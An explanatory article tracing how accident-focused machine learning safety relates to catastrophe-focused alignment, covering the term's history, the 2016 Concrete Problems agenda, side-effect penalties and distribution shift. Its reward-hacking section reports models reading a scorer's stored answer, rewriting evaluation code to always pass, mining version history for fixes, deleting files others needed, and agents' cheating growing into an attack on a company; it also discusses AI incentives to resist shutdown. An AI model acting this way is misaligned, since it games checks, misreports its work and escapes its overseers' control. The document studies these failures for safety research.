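# Accident-focused machine learning safety and its relation to catastrophe-focused alignment

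## What counts as an accident, alignment and catastrophic risk

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Since about 2016 the phrase has covered two bodies of work. One deals with accidents in machine learning systems, such as a car that misreads the road or a medical classifier that fails on images from a new scanner. The other deals with AI systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Researchers in both areas use many of the same terms but disagree about whether they share a subject. The same disagreement appears in the rival definitions of the field in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025).

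### Two ways for a learning system to fail

In machine learning, engineers choose an objective function, a formula that scores a system's behaviour, instead of writing rules for the system to follow. A training procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers until the score is good. In supervised learning, the training data are examples with correct answers, such as a photograph labelled "cyclist". The objective function measures how far the system's answers are from the labels, and training reduces the average error. In reinforcement learning, the system, called an agent, takes actions in a real or simulated environment and receives a number, called the reward, instead of correct answers. Training favours actions that lead to a high total reward over time.

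Suppose a company trains a driving system on recordings from Arizona and then sells the car in Norway. The first snowfall hides the lane markings, the cameras return images unlike anything in the training data, and the car drifts into oncoming traffic. The company chose the right objective function, which rewarded keeping to the lane and avoiding collisions, but the system did not do these things reliably outside the conditions it was trained in. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Robustness is the ability to keep working under such unusual inputs, or under corrupted or hostile ones, such as a stop sign with a sticker added to fool the camera. Anomaly detection is a more modest aim, because the system need not drive well in snow as long as it detects that snow is unlike its training data, slows down and returns control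 to the driver.

Now suppose the car sees well in snow, but the company rewarded short journeys and penalised only collisions. The car takes slushy bends at full speed, forces other drivers into the ditch without touching them, and earns an excellent score. More pictures of snow would not help, because the car has the wrong goal and sharper perception would only make it better at pursuing that goal. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

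*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) distinguishes two ways an agent can do harm even after verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that software meets its specification. A proof about an agent shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The agent can still do harm because φ is false in the real world (there is snow on the road, for example) or because ψ was never what anybody wanted. The paper's example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The requirement should have been a clean floor. A proof can't catch this mistake, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check ψ against.

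Russell and colleagues also allow for a mixed case, in which satisfying the requirement is harmless until an assumption fails. For example, driving at the posted limit is tolerable on dry asphalt but dangerous on ice, and an investigator could reasonably classify the resulting crash under either heading. *AI Accidents*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same division into robustness failures and specification failures, and adds assurance failures, where people cannot properly monitor or control the system while it runs.

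### Accident, misuse, alignment, catastrophe

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from how people designed or trained a machine learning system. Both snow crashes are accidents in this sense. Misuse is deliberate, as when somebody steers the car into a crowd to cause harm.

Some researchers think the terms "accident" and "misuse" leave too much out. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discussions that use these terms tend to stop at the last step in the causal chain, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. If the carmaker skipped winter testing because a rival was about to launch, the race to launch is one of the causes, and a rule about software will not address it. This is usually called structural risk. David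 Krueger, a machine learning researcher and a founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute, argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Krueger expects reckless deployment, whereas "accident" suggests bad luck. The user johnswentworth replied in the comments that in industry the word usually means a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated". That seems to be how engineers use the word, and it leaves the question of blame open.

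Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Definitions differ over whose goals count. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* defines alignment more narrowly, as concerning only what an AI wants, so an AI that fails its users because it does not know how to do the job is not necessarily misaligned. "Wants" here is shorthand for the outcomes that a system's behaviour tends towards. By Krueger's definition, the car in a hurry is misaligned but the car that cannot see in snow is not.

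Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control. The definition of an accident doesn't limit its size, so a catastrophe that resulted from a badly chosen objective would also be an accident.

The argument that the vacuum cleaner's mistake could grow that large depends on people losing the ability to correct it. When the vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt, the owner switches it off. Russell and colleagues point out that a system which picks the actions that best complete its task has a reason to prevent a shutdown, since it cannot complete the task afterwards. For similar reasons, it would benefit from acquiring information, resources and freedom of action. A vacuum cleaner is too limited to do any of this, but a system that plans well across many situations might, and its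 designers would then lose the chance to repair the objective.

Burden and colleagues review several objections. If progress is gradual, developers may notice this behaviour in moderately capable systems and design it out of later ones. Understanding what an operator means is also part of being capable, so it may be hard to build a highly intelligent system that crudely misreads its instructions. But they note that a system's ability to deceive might improve suddenly even if everything else improves slowly. They conclude that the case for existential risk remains plausible.

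### How the label "AI safety" spread

Concern about harmful software agents is older than the label. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, described a robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent that frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed a remedy for planning programs, which choose sequences of actions to reach a goal. The user states conditions that no action may make false, such as that no file may disappear unless a copy exists on tape. Before adding an action to its plan, the program checks the action's effects against every condition. If deleting a document would break one, the program can archive the document first, or it must drop that action and look for another, even if this means refusing a direct order. Weld and Etzioni called an agent "safe" if it was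 guaranteed to respect all such conditions. The method assumes that the program knows the starting state of the world completely and that its actions have fully predictable effects, so an unforeseen event such as snow would make it fail. They were concerned with ordinary harms, and warned that society would reject autonomous agents that nobody could credibly make safe.

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) proposed a new field, "AI Safety Engineering", for systems at or above human ability. They argued that simple constraints on behaviour have no value for such systems, because an AI smarter than its makers can get around them. They wanted systems with human-friendly values that would provably keep those values while improving themselves. As a stopgap they discussed sealed hardware and "safe questions", whose answers a person can check without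 the machine's help. The Lifeboat Foundation credits Yampolskiy with coining "AI safety" in a 2011 publication, but this is weak evidence that he was first, since the foundation was giving him an award in 2025 and the term joins two common words. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) also used the language of safety engineering for general AI. People whose main concern was superintelligence were therefore borrowing from engineering before machine learning researchers took much notice of them.

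The two concerns came together publicly in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico. The institute and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which eventually gathered more than 11,000 signatures. Weld and Etzioni signed it, as did Yampolskiy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

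The letter was easy to sign because its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. It does not use the word "safety" either. That label came from people around the letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), divided the early signatories into "AI scientists" and "AI safety researchers", and put Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the second group. Days later, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's programme, explaining that "AI safety is important", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

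The longer document behind the letter, by Russell and colleagues, has a short-term and a long-term part, and the computer science in both falls under the same four headings.

| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a self-driving car meets formal constraints | Proving properties of systems that repeatedly modify themselves |
| Validity | The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt | Agents that manipulate their own reward signals |
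| Security | Keeping attackers out of AI systems | "Containers" for systems that might themselves do harm |
| Control | Handing control between an automated vehicle and a person | Systems that do not resist shutdown |

Russell and colleagues justify the long-term column by analogy with home insurance, arguing that a modest investment makes sense as long as the chance of building very capable AI is non-negligible. The parallel headings also imply that work on today's failures is an early stage of work on much larger ones. This is persuasive for some rows, but in others the two problems share little beyond the heading. For example, handing control smoothly to a human driver has little to do with handling a machine that has an incentive to prevent the handover.

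### Two histories of the same words

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026), Krueger recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the label "AI safety" around 2015. He views this as "an effort to legitimize" their concern by broadening it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he thinks it partly worked. A fellow research director at the UK institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Krueger says people had popularised the longer phrase to fight the dilution of the shorter one. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he adds that the 2016 agenda and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference brought the subject some legitimacy.

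This is one participant's recollection, about a decade after the event, and it attributes a motive to other people without citing a document in which they state it. Some writing from the period is consistent with it. In October 2017 Lee Sharkey, in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, urged the AI safety community to speak of "AI accidents" more often and to change how it used "AI risk", because choosing its language strategically could help its aims. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opens by saying that its two authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. That is what one would expect if researchers had been keeping extinction in the background, but Krueger co-wrote the paper, so it is hardly independent support.

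Burden and colleagues describe this history without any rebranding. In their account, the subject is always existential risk and only the method changes. Speculation about "ultraintelligent" machines gave way in the 2000s to decision theory, chiefly in the work of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. After 2014, the publicity around Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew in talent and funding, while deep learning made experiments worthwhile by giving researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like. On this account, people who feared extinction took up ordinary machine learning problems because they could finally learn something from them. The two histories are compatible, since a person can find a research problem both informative and respectable. But accident research should have little bearing on catastrophe if the field broadened mainly for show, whereas its results should carry over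 if the broadening followed the science.

Outsiders do not seem to have noticed AI safety broadening much. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes a field that formed around fears of AI endangering humanity, and *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) treats extinction as the field's distinctive scenario, a scale of concern rare in engineering disciplines. Meanwhile, "alignment" had come into use as a more specific term. A discussion titled *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* traces it to Stuart Russell's phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay, and dates its wider use to 2018. Its meaning has since shifted too. Krueger recently spoke with a researcher who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

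The vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to whether accident research and catastrophe-focused alignment form one tradition, two traditions, or different aims described in the same words. Stated aims are the obvious alternative, but if Krueger is even partly right, some authors had reasons to state them selectively. Methods are harder to misrepresent, because a technique for recognising snow either helps with a wrongly chosen goal or does not. It also matters who does the work, whether they move between the two kinds of problem, and whether they are trying to convince conference reviewers, regulators or the public. Funding matters too, though a funder's purpose can differ from the researcher's. Musk's $10 million, for example, passed through an institute devoted to existential risk and paid for research under a letter that never mentioned existential risk.

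## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016

In June 2016, seventeen months after the open letter, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the agenda that Krueger credits with bringing the subject some legitimacy in machine learning. Amodei and colleagues describe five research problems, suggest first experiments on each, and illustrate all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They list distribution shift and reward hacking together as two kinds of accident. Much of the later argument over whether AI safety is one field concerns whether those two problems belong together.

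### The authors and their readers

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, which was then six months old. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute programme that Musk's donation had started. The people they thank for comments and discussion include Krueger and Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the research agenda behind the 2015 letter.

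Several of the six later worked mainly on very capable AI. Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Schulman worked there for a time in 2024. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and then led safety work at the US government's AI safety institute. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Later careers are weak evidence of earlier intentions, but these suggest that the six cared about more than household robots when they wrote the paper.

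*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mostly avoids discussing superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom's book once as an example of an extreme scenario, then argue that accidents can be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that these tend to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), Google's announcement of the paper, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". But it also described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems, and the paper's conclusion calls it prudent to prepare for larger accidents even though their risk is hard to gauge. Amodei and colleagues were therefore asking machine learning researchers to work on small failures partly to prepare for larger ones. This is compatible with the histories of the label given by Krueger and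 by Burden and colleagues.

### Three places where a design can go wrong

The paper's fuller definition of an accident is a case in which a designer had some objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Whether a result counts as an accident therefore depends on what the designer intended. Amodei and colleagues then sort accidents by where in the design process the mistake enters.

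A designer may write down the wrong objective function, and then the system does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In other cases the designer can recognise good behaviour, but it is impractical to check for it often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few checks. Even with the right objective, a system may do harm because it has too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too simple for the job.

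| Where the mistake enters | Problem | What the cleaning robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Covers a mess with something it cannot see through |
| Objective too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throws away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can rarely ask whose things they are |
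| Poor data or learning | Safe exploration | Tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Poor data or learning | Distribution shift | Brings harsh factory cleaners into an office, or washes a pet with soap |

Scalable oversight is the least familiar of these problems. The robot's true objective might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody will do that thousands of times during training. Amodei and colleagues propose a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, while the designer still judges it on all of them. The agent has to find signals that predict the reward and are easier to get. It might learn that asking the user "is the room clean?" gives nearly the same answer as a long inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt is a rougher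 but still useful guide. It also has to learn when a signal stops working, as when the robot sweeps dirt under the rug and the user's first impression no longer predicts the result of a full inspection. As a first experiment, they suggest giving the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and seeing whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw every reward.

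"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gives reasons for expecting all five problems to grow. Reinforcement learning ties a system closely to its surroundings, more complex surroundings contain more things to damage, and a system that controls machinery directly can do harm that no one has a chance to stop. A speech recogniser that only makes suggestions has little potential to cause such harm.

### Why "don't change anything" is hard to write down

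"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses side effects to show that an apparently simple instruction can be hard to specify fully. Suppose a robot must move a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase, because breaking it doesn't lower the reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list every object worth protecting.

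Amodei and colleagues therefore look for a general penalty on change. They expect side effects to be harmful on average, since people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a random disturbance is more likely to spoil the arrangement than to improve it. Let s₀ be the state of the office when the robot starts, sₜ its state at a later time t, and d some measure of the distance between two states. The simplest proposal is to have the robot maximise

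task reward − λ · d(sₜ, s₀)

where λ is a number that sets how heavily change counts. A broken vase makes the office differ from its starting state, so the robot goes round it.

Then an employee walks in and moves a chair. The distance from the starting state, s₀, grows even though the robot did nothing, and the robot can now improve its score by putting the chair back or by keeping the employee out of the room. A penalty on this distance gives the robot a reason to resist every change, including changes caused by other people or ordinary events.

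A better comparison is with what would have happened without the robot's interference. An agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. Let π₀ be a policy of standing still with every motor off. The robot predicts the state of the office at time t under each policy, and the penalty becomes

d(sₜ under π, sₜ under π₀).

The employee moves the chair in both predictions, so the robot isn't penalized for that change. It is still penalized for the vase, which breaks only in the prediction where the robot barges past it.

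This works as long as standing still is harmless. If a robot's motors cut out while it is carrying a heavy box, it may drop the box. The do-nothing prediction then includes a damaged floor, so a robot that drops the box through carelessness receives no penalty for the damage, because the two predictions match. Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing π₀ with a policy known to be safe but inefficient and improving it from there, though this helps only where such a policy is available.

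The distance measure causes trouble whichever baseline the designer picks. A spinning fan counts as constant change if the description of the office records the angle of each blade, but as no change if it records only that the fan is on. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and a general penalty was meant to spare the designer that decision.

Another idea is to penalise the robot for getting into a position where it could do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One candidate for this penalty is empowerment, an existing measure of how much information, in bits, an agent's possible actions carry about its future surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can only press it or not. An agent has maximum empowerment if a bystander writes down its every move, even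 if it affects nothing except the notebook. And a robot penalised for empowerment can reduce the penalty by smashing the vase now, which removes its option of smashing the vase later.

The paper reports no results for these proposals. It offers them as starting points for experiments in toy environments, where an agent has to move a block around vases that are arranged differently each time.

### Reward hacking as a general problem

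A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes. If its designer rewards it for using bleach, because bleach use usually tracks cleaning success, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues argue that such failures have common causes, which makes them a proper subject for research rather than just a series of design mistakes. One cause is that the robot can confirm the state of the office only through imperfect sensors. Another is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody optimises hard for the measure. They also point out that a reward has to be computed somewhere physical, in a sensor or a set of transistors, so an agent with enough freedom of action could alter the machinery and give itself a high score, which researchers call wireheading.

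The paper lists about ten possible remedies for reward hacking but presents none as sufficient alone. Careful engineering of the reward code would help, though it will not catch every bug. Capping the reward would rule out strategies with very large payoffs, but it would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Designers could also plant trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would not exploit, and stop any agent that exploits one. According to the paper, a capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while still doing something harmful but less obvious.

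They thought that the relatively simple systems of 2016 might not have the problem, or that developers could correct it in testing without much harm.

### Two literatures on one list

Some of the five problems had been studied more than others. Amodei and colleagues say that safe exploration and distribution shift already had a sizeable body of research, and those parts of the paper mostly review it. Safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five and had whole surveys devoted to it. Work on distribution shift drew on statistics and econometrics as well as machine learning. The methods in both areas have long histories. Amodei and colleagues found less to review on side effects and reward hacking, and to a lesser extent on oversight, and they describe their aim there as exploratory.

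Much of the earlier work that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" identifies came from people worried about superintelligence. The paper traces the side-effects problem to informal writing on "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre founded by Nick Bostrom. Its discussion of reward hacking cites Dewey, whose work it also lists under that institute. It credits MIRI with earlier studies of wireheading, at "a more philosophical level" than its own.

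In a closing section on related efforts, Amodei and colleagues place themselves between two communities, neither of which had done much with modern machine learning. One studies cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical equipment) and had formally verified the entire US aircraft collision avoidance system, but such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. They call the other the "futurist community", which includes the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. They say they differ from the futurists in studying practical problems by experiment, and that this work should be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

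The list therefore joins a mainstream literature on unreliable learning to a small, mostly theoretical one on wrong goals, and classifies the problems in both by where the design went wrong. This is a reasonable way to organise failures but, like the shared headings in the agenda behind the 2015 letter, it does not show that progress on one half will help with the other. Scalable oversight is the most plausible link between them, because a system whose behaviour is checked against its true objective only a few times must generalise from those cases to new ones, much as a classifier must generalise to new images. Side effects and safe exploration also share a technique, which is to start from a policy known to be safe and depart from it cautiously. But the paper contains no experiment in which a method developed for one half works on the other.

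### Raji and Dobbe's test against real incidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a short workshop paper from the AI Now Institute at New York University, Raji and Dobbe (2024) asked how well this vocabulary describes real failures. They took three of the five problems and looked for real cases of each.

They chose two fatal car crashes as examples for safe exploration. Carmakers collect data on public roads to improve their driving systems, so other road users bear the risk of the learning, which is very close to what the term means. In May 2016, about six weeks before Google announced the five problems, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Florida after failing to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona.

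The vocabulary fits up to this point, and later technical work had even added terms for a missing supervisor and for a system that people can safely interrupt. But Raji and Dobbe report that US crash investigators emphasized other causes. In both cases, a safety mechanism existed and people did not engage with it. Uber's managers could review how their operators behaved in the vehicles but rarely did, and the investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have overridden the system at any moment but had come to rely on it too much, and the car's method of checking the driver's attention did not work well.

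Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a class action over the exposure of subscribers' private viewing records. Amodei and colleagues write as though a side effect is something the designer overlooked. Raji and Dobbe reply that whoever controls a system may knowingly harm others, and that building a model can do harm before the model is ever used, for instance to the poorly paid workers who label its data.

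For scalable oversight, they use the example of Watson, the IBM system on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so its advice came from official guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved an unusually effective drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, experts rewrote the guidelines for treating lung cancer. Four cases were far too few to change Watson's recommendations. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient before the programme closed.

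Raji and Dobbe conclude that official accounts rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. They want safety research to start from real cases, cover ordinary engineering work such as integration and maintenance, and give the people affected a say in what a system must not do.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" aims to identify open technical problems, and it says that methods for limiting side effects could never replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each system might fail. It lists privacy, fairness and policy as related subjects with their own literatures. By its definition, the exposure of Netflix's records was probably not an accident, since people decided to run the contest that way and no learning system misbehaved. Watson is also an awkward fit, because its trouble seems to have been the data it learned from more than the difficulty of checking its objective.

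The choice of cases also limits the result. Raji and Dobbe picked incidents to match three problems and left out distribution shift and reward hacking. But one car failed to recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and another failed to recognise a white truck against the sky. These perception failures, which they discuss only briefly, look a lot like distribution shift. If either car had recognised what was in front of it, the human's inattention would not have mattered.

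The reply does not undermine the Uber finding. The company had an oversight tool and did not use it, and a better algorithm would not have changed that. Whether this generalises to catastrophic risk depends on how much people remain the final safeguard. Amodei and colleagues expected systems to act with less and less supervision, so fewer accidents would depend on an inattentive human supervisor. But companies decide how much supervision to remove, and they can do so as carelessly as Uber did.

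### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Of the five problems, reward hacking has changed the most since 2016. Testers now routinely find it in language models that write and run code. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score automatically, and an agent can game the scoring program.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is an early and detailed account from METR, a non-profit that began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. In one test, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write very fast code for a graphics chip. The model's program instead searched the running test's memory, found and returned the correct answer the scorer had already computed, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. In another test, o3 replaced the evaluation code with a version that always returned a perfect score. The 2016 paper had described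 such tampering with the reward machinery as possible in principle.

In older cases, the AI could not have known that it was cheating. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, had no concept of what the game's designers wanted. METR found that ignorance no longer explains the cheating. When asked ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where the evaluators tried them, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when they presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences. o3's cheating is a failure of alignment by Krueger's narrow definition, which separates what an AI "wants" from what it is able to do.

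How often models cheat depends heavily on the test. In the same evaluations, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best series across model generations. The team, from the data company Scale AI, examined records of runs that had passed a benchmark to check whether the model had passed legitimately. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models repair faults in real software projects, the most common trick was searching the project's version history for the fix a human programmer had later written.

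| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Share with confirmed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise and the fall are both too large to be noise, but the percentages should be compared with care. A task counts as hacked if any successful attempt at it involved hacking, and the test conditions differed between models. A model that stops cheating may also fail the task, which removes that task from the comparison. Luo and colleagues checked for this in Anthropic's models by looking at the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Fable 5 had hacked 67% of them, so most of the drop is real.

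Models may still attempt hacks even when few succeed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) removed the later fixes from the version history and cut off the network, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, mostly on the hardest problems and usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers.

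Some evidence suggests that training causes reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% rate of DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero by adding reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the survey calls it suggestive. The survey also advises against pooling rates from different tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants known loopholes in 21 text games much as the 2016 paper proposed planting trip wires, supports this advice. It found that a model's rate of cheating on one kind of loophole did not predict its rate on another.

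The spread is just as wide outside coding benchmarks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates in early December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, with a margin of error of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Amodei and colleagues would have called this a side effect, and it is nearly the same mistake as that of Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting agent of 1994. The category of cheating has evidently widened to include most ways of reaching a goal that the user would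 not accept.

The newest models' low scores could mean that developers have made real progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of internal coding work, and credits changes throughout training, from the choice of data to the grading of answers. But METR had warned in 2025 that a sudden absence of blatant cheating would call for closer checks. If developers penalise a model for the cheating that a monitor catches, training also rewards any cheating that the monitor misses. METR preferred to repair the scoring code each time, which is ordinary engineering but can be slow. Luo and colleagues found that after they blocked one route to an answer, the same information could still be reachable by another.

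METR judged the cheating of 2025 fairly harmless in itself because it was so easy to spot. It worried more that training on tasks with loopholes would favour models that deceive their developers over models that do as people intend. The harm became more direct in July 2026, when an attempt by OpenAI's agents to fool an automated scorer grew into an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes.

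Evaluators have accordingly reclassified reward hacking. Gray Swan lists it under "loss of control". Anthropic, which two of the paper's six authors helped to found, now covers the two halves of the 2016 list in different chapters. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 discusses reward hacking in the chapter on alignment, and resistance to hostile instructions hidden in web pages, a robustness problem, under "agentic safety".

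## Robustness, distribution shift and anomaly detection

Distribution shift is easy to miss because developers usually test a system on data much like its training data. Researchers have tried to predict how many more mistakes a system will make in use, to detect unfamiliar inputs, and to train the system so that such inputs do less harm. Most of this work concerns systems that misread an input. It is relevant to alignment only if the methods also help with a system that reads its input correctly but pursues the wrong goal.

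### Predicting errors in a new setting

Let p₀ be the distribution of the training data and p* the distribution of the data the system encounters in use. Both are distributions over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. Developers usually have many labelled examples from p₀. They may also have inputs from p*, but not their labels.

Suppose a company builds a pedestrian detector from photographs, 90% of them taken by day and 10% at night. The detector gets 2% of the day images and 20% of the night images wrong. If the company tests it on fresh images in the same proportions, it measures an error of

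0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

A customer then runs the detector around the clock, so half of its images come from the night, and the error becomes

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

The detector is no worse on either kind of image than it was in the test. It just meets the hard kind more often.

The company could have predicted the 11% from the customer's unlabelled photographs if it was willing to assume that

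p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x).

Under the covariate-shift assumption, the mix of images may change between training and use, but each image has the same correct label in both settings. The company can then give each labelled test image the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), which is how many times as common such an image is in use as in training. A day image gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a night image gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average error is 11%, and calculating it requires no new labels. The company can also use the weights in training, so that the detector learns as if half its data were night images.

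Reweighting becomes unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. If only one training image in a thousand were taken at night, each night image would get a weight of 500, and a test set of 1,000 images would contain about one of them. Half of the estimate would then depend on whether the detector got that image right. If the training data contained no night images, there would be none to reweight.

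The assumption that p(y | x) stays the same is harder to deal with, because unlabelled data cannot show whether it holds. Suppose the system also reads road markings, and a yellow line that separates opposing traffic in the training country means "no parking" in the customer's. The photographs look alike in both countries, so comparing them would not reveal the difference. Only somebody who knows the correct labels in the customer's country would notice it. A company that relies on the assumption may therefore get a reassuring estimate and no warning that it is wrong. Other methods make assumptions that are easier to check, but all of them assume that something stays the same.

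### Recognising the unfamiliar

A system might flag the inputs most likely to cause errors, even if nobody can say how many errors to expect. The usual starting point is a method from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Dan Hendrycks later became director of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit.

An image classifier ends by giving each possible class k a raw score z_k. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

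p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The classifier picks the class with the largest p_k. The baseline method uses that value, the maximum softmax probability, to measure how familiar an input is, and flags the input when the value falls below a chosen threshold. It needs no extra training.

A classifier's softmax values look like probabilities but are poor measures of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average "confidence" was 91%. Softmax values can still help detect anomalies, because they tend to be even higher for familiar images.

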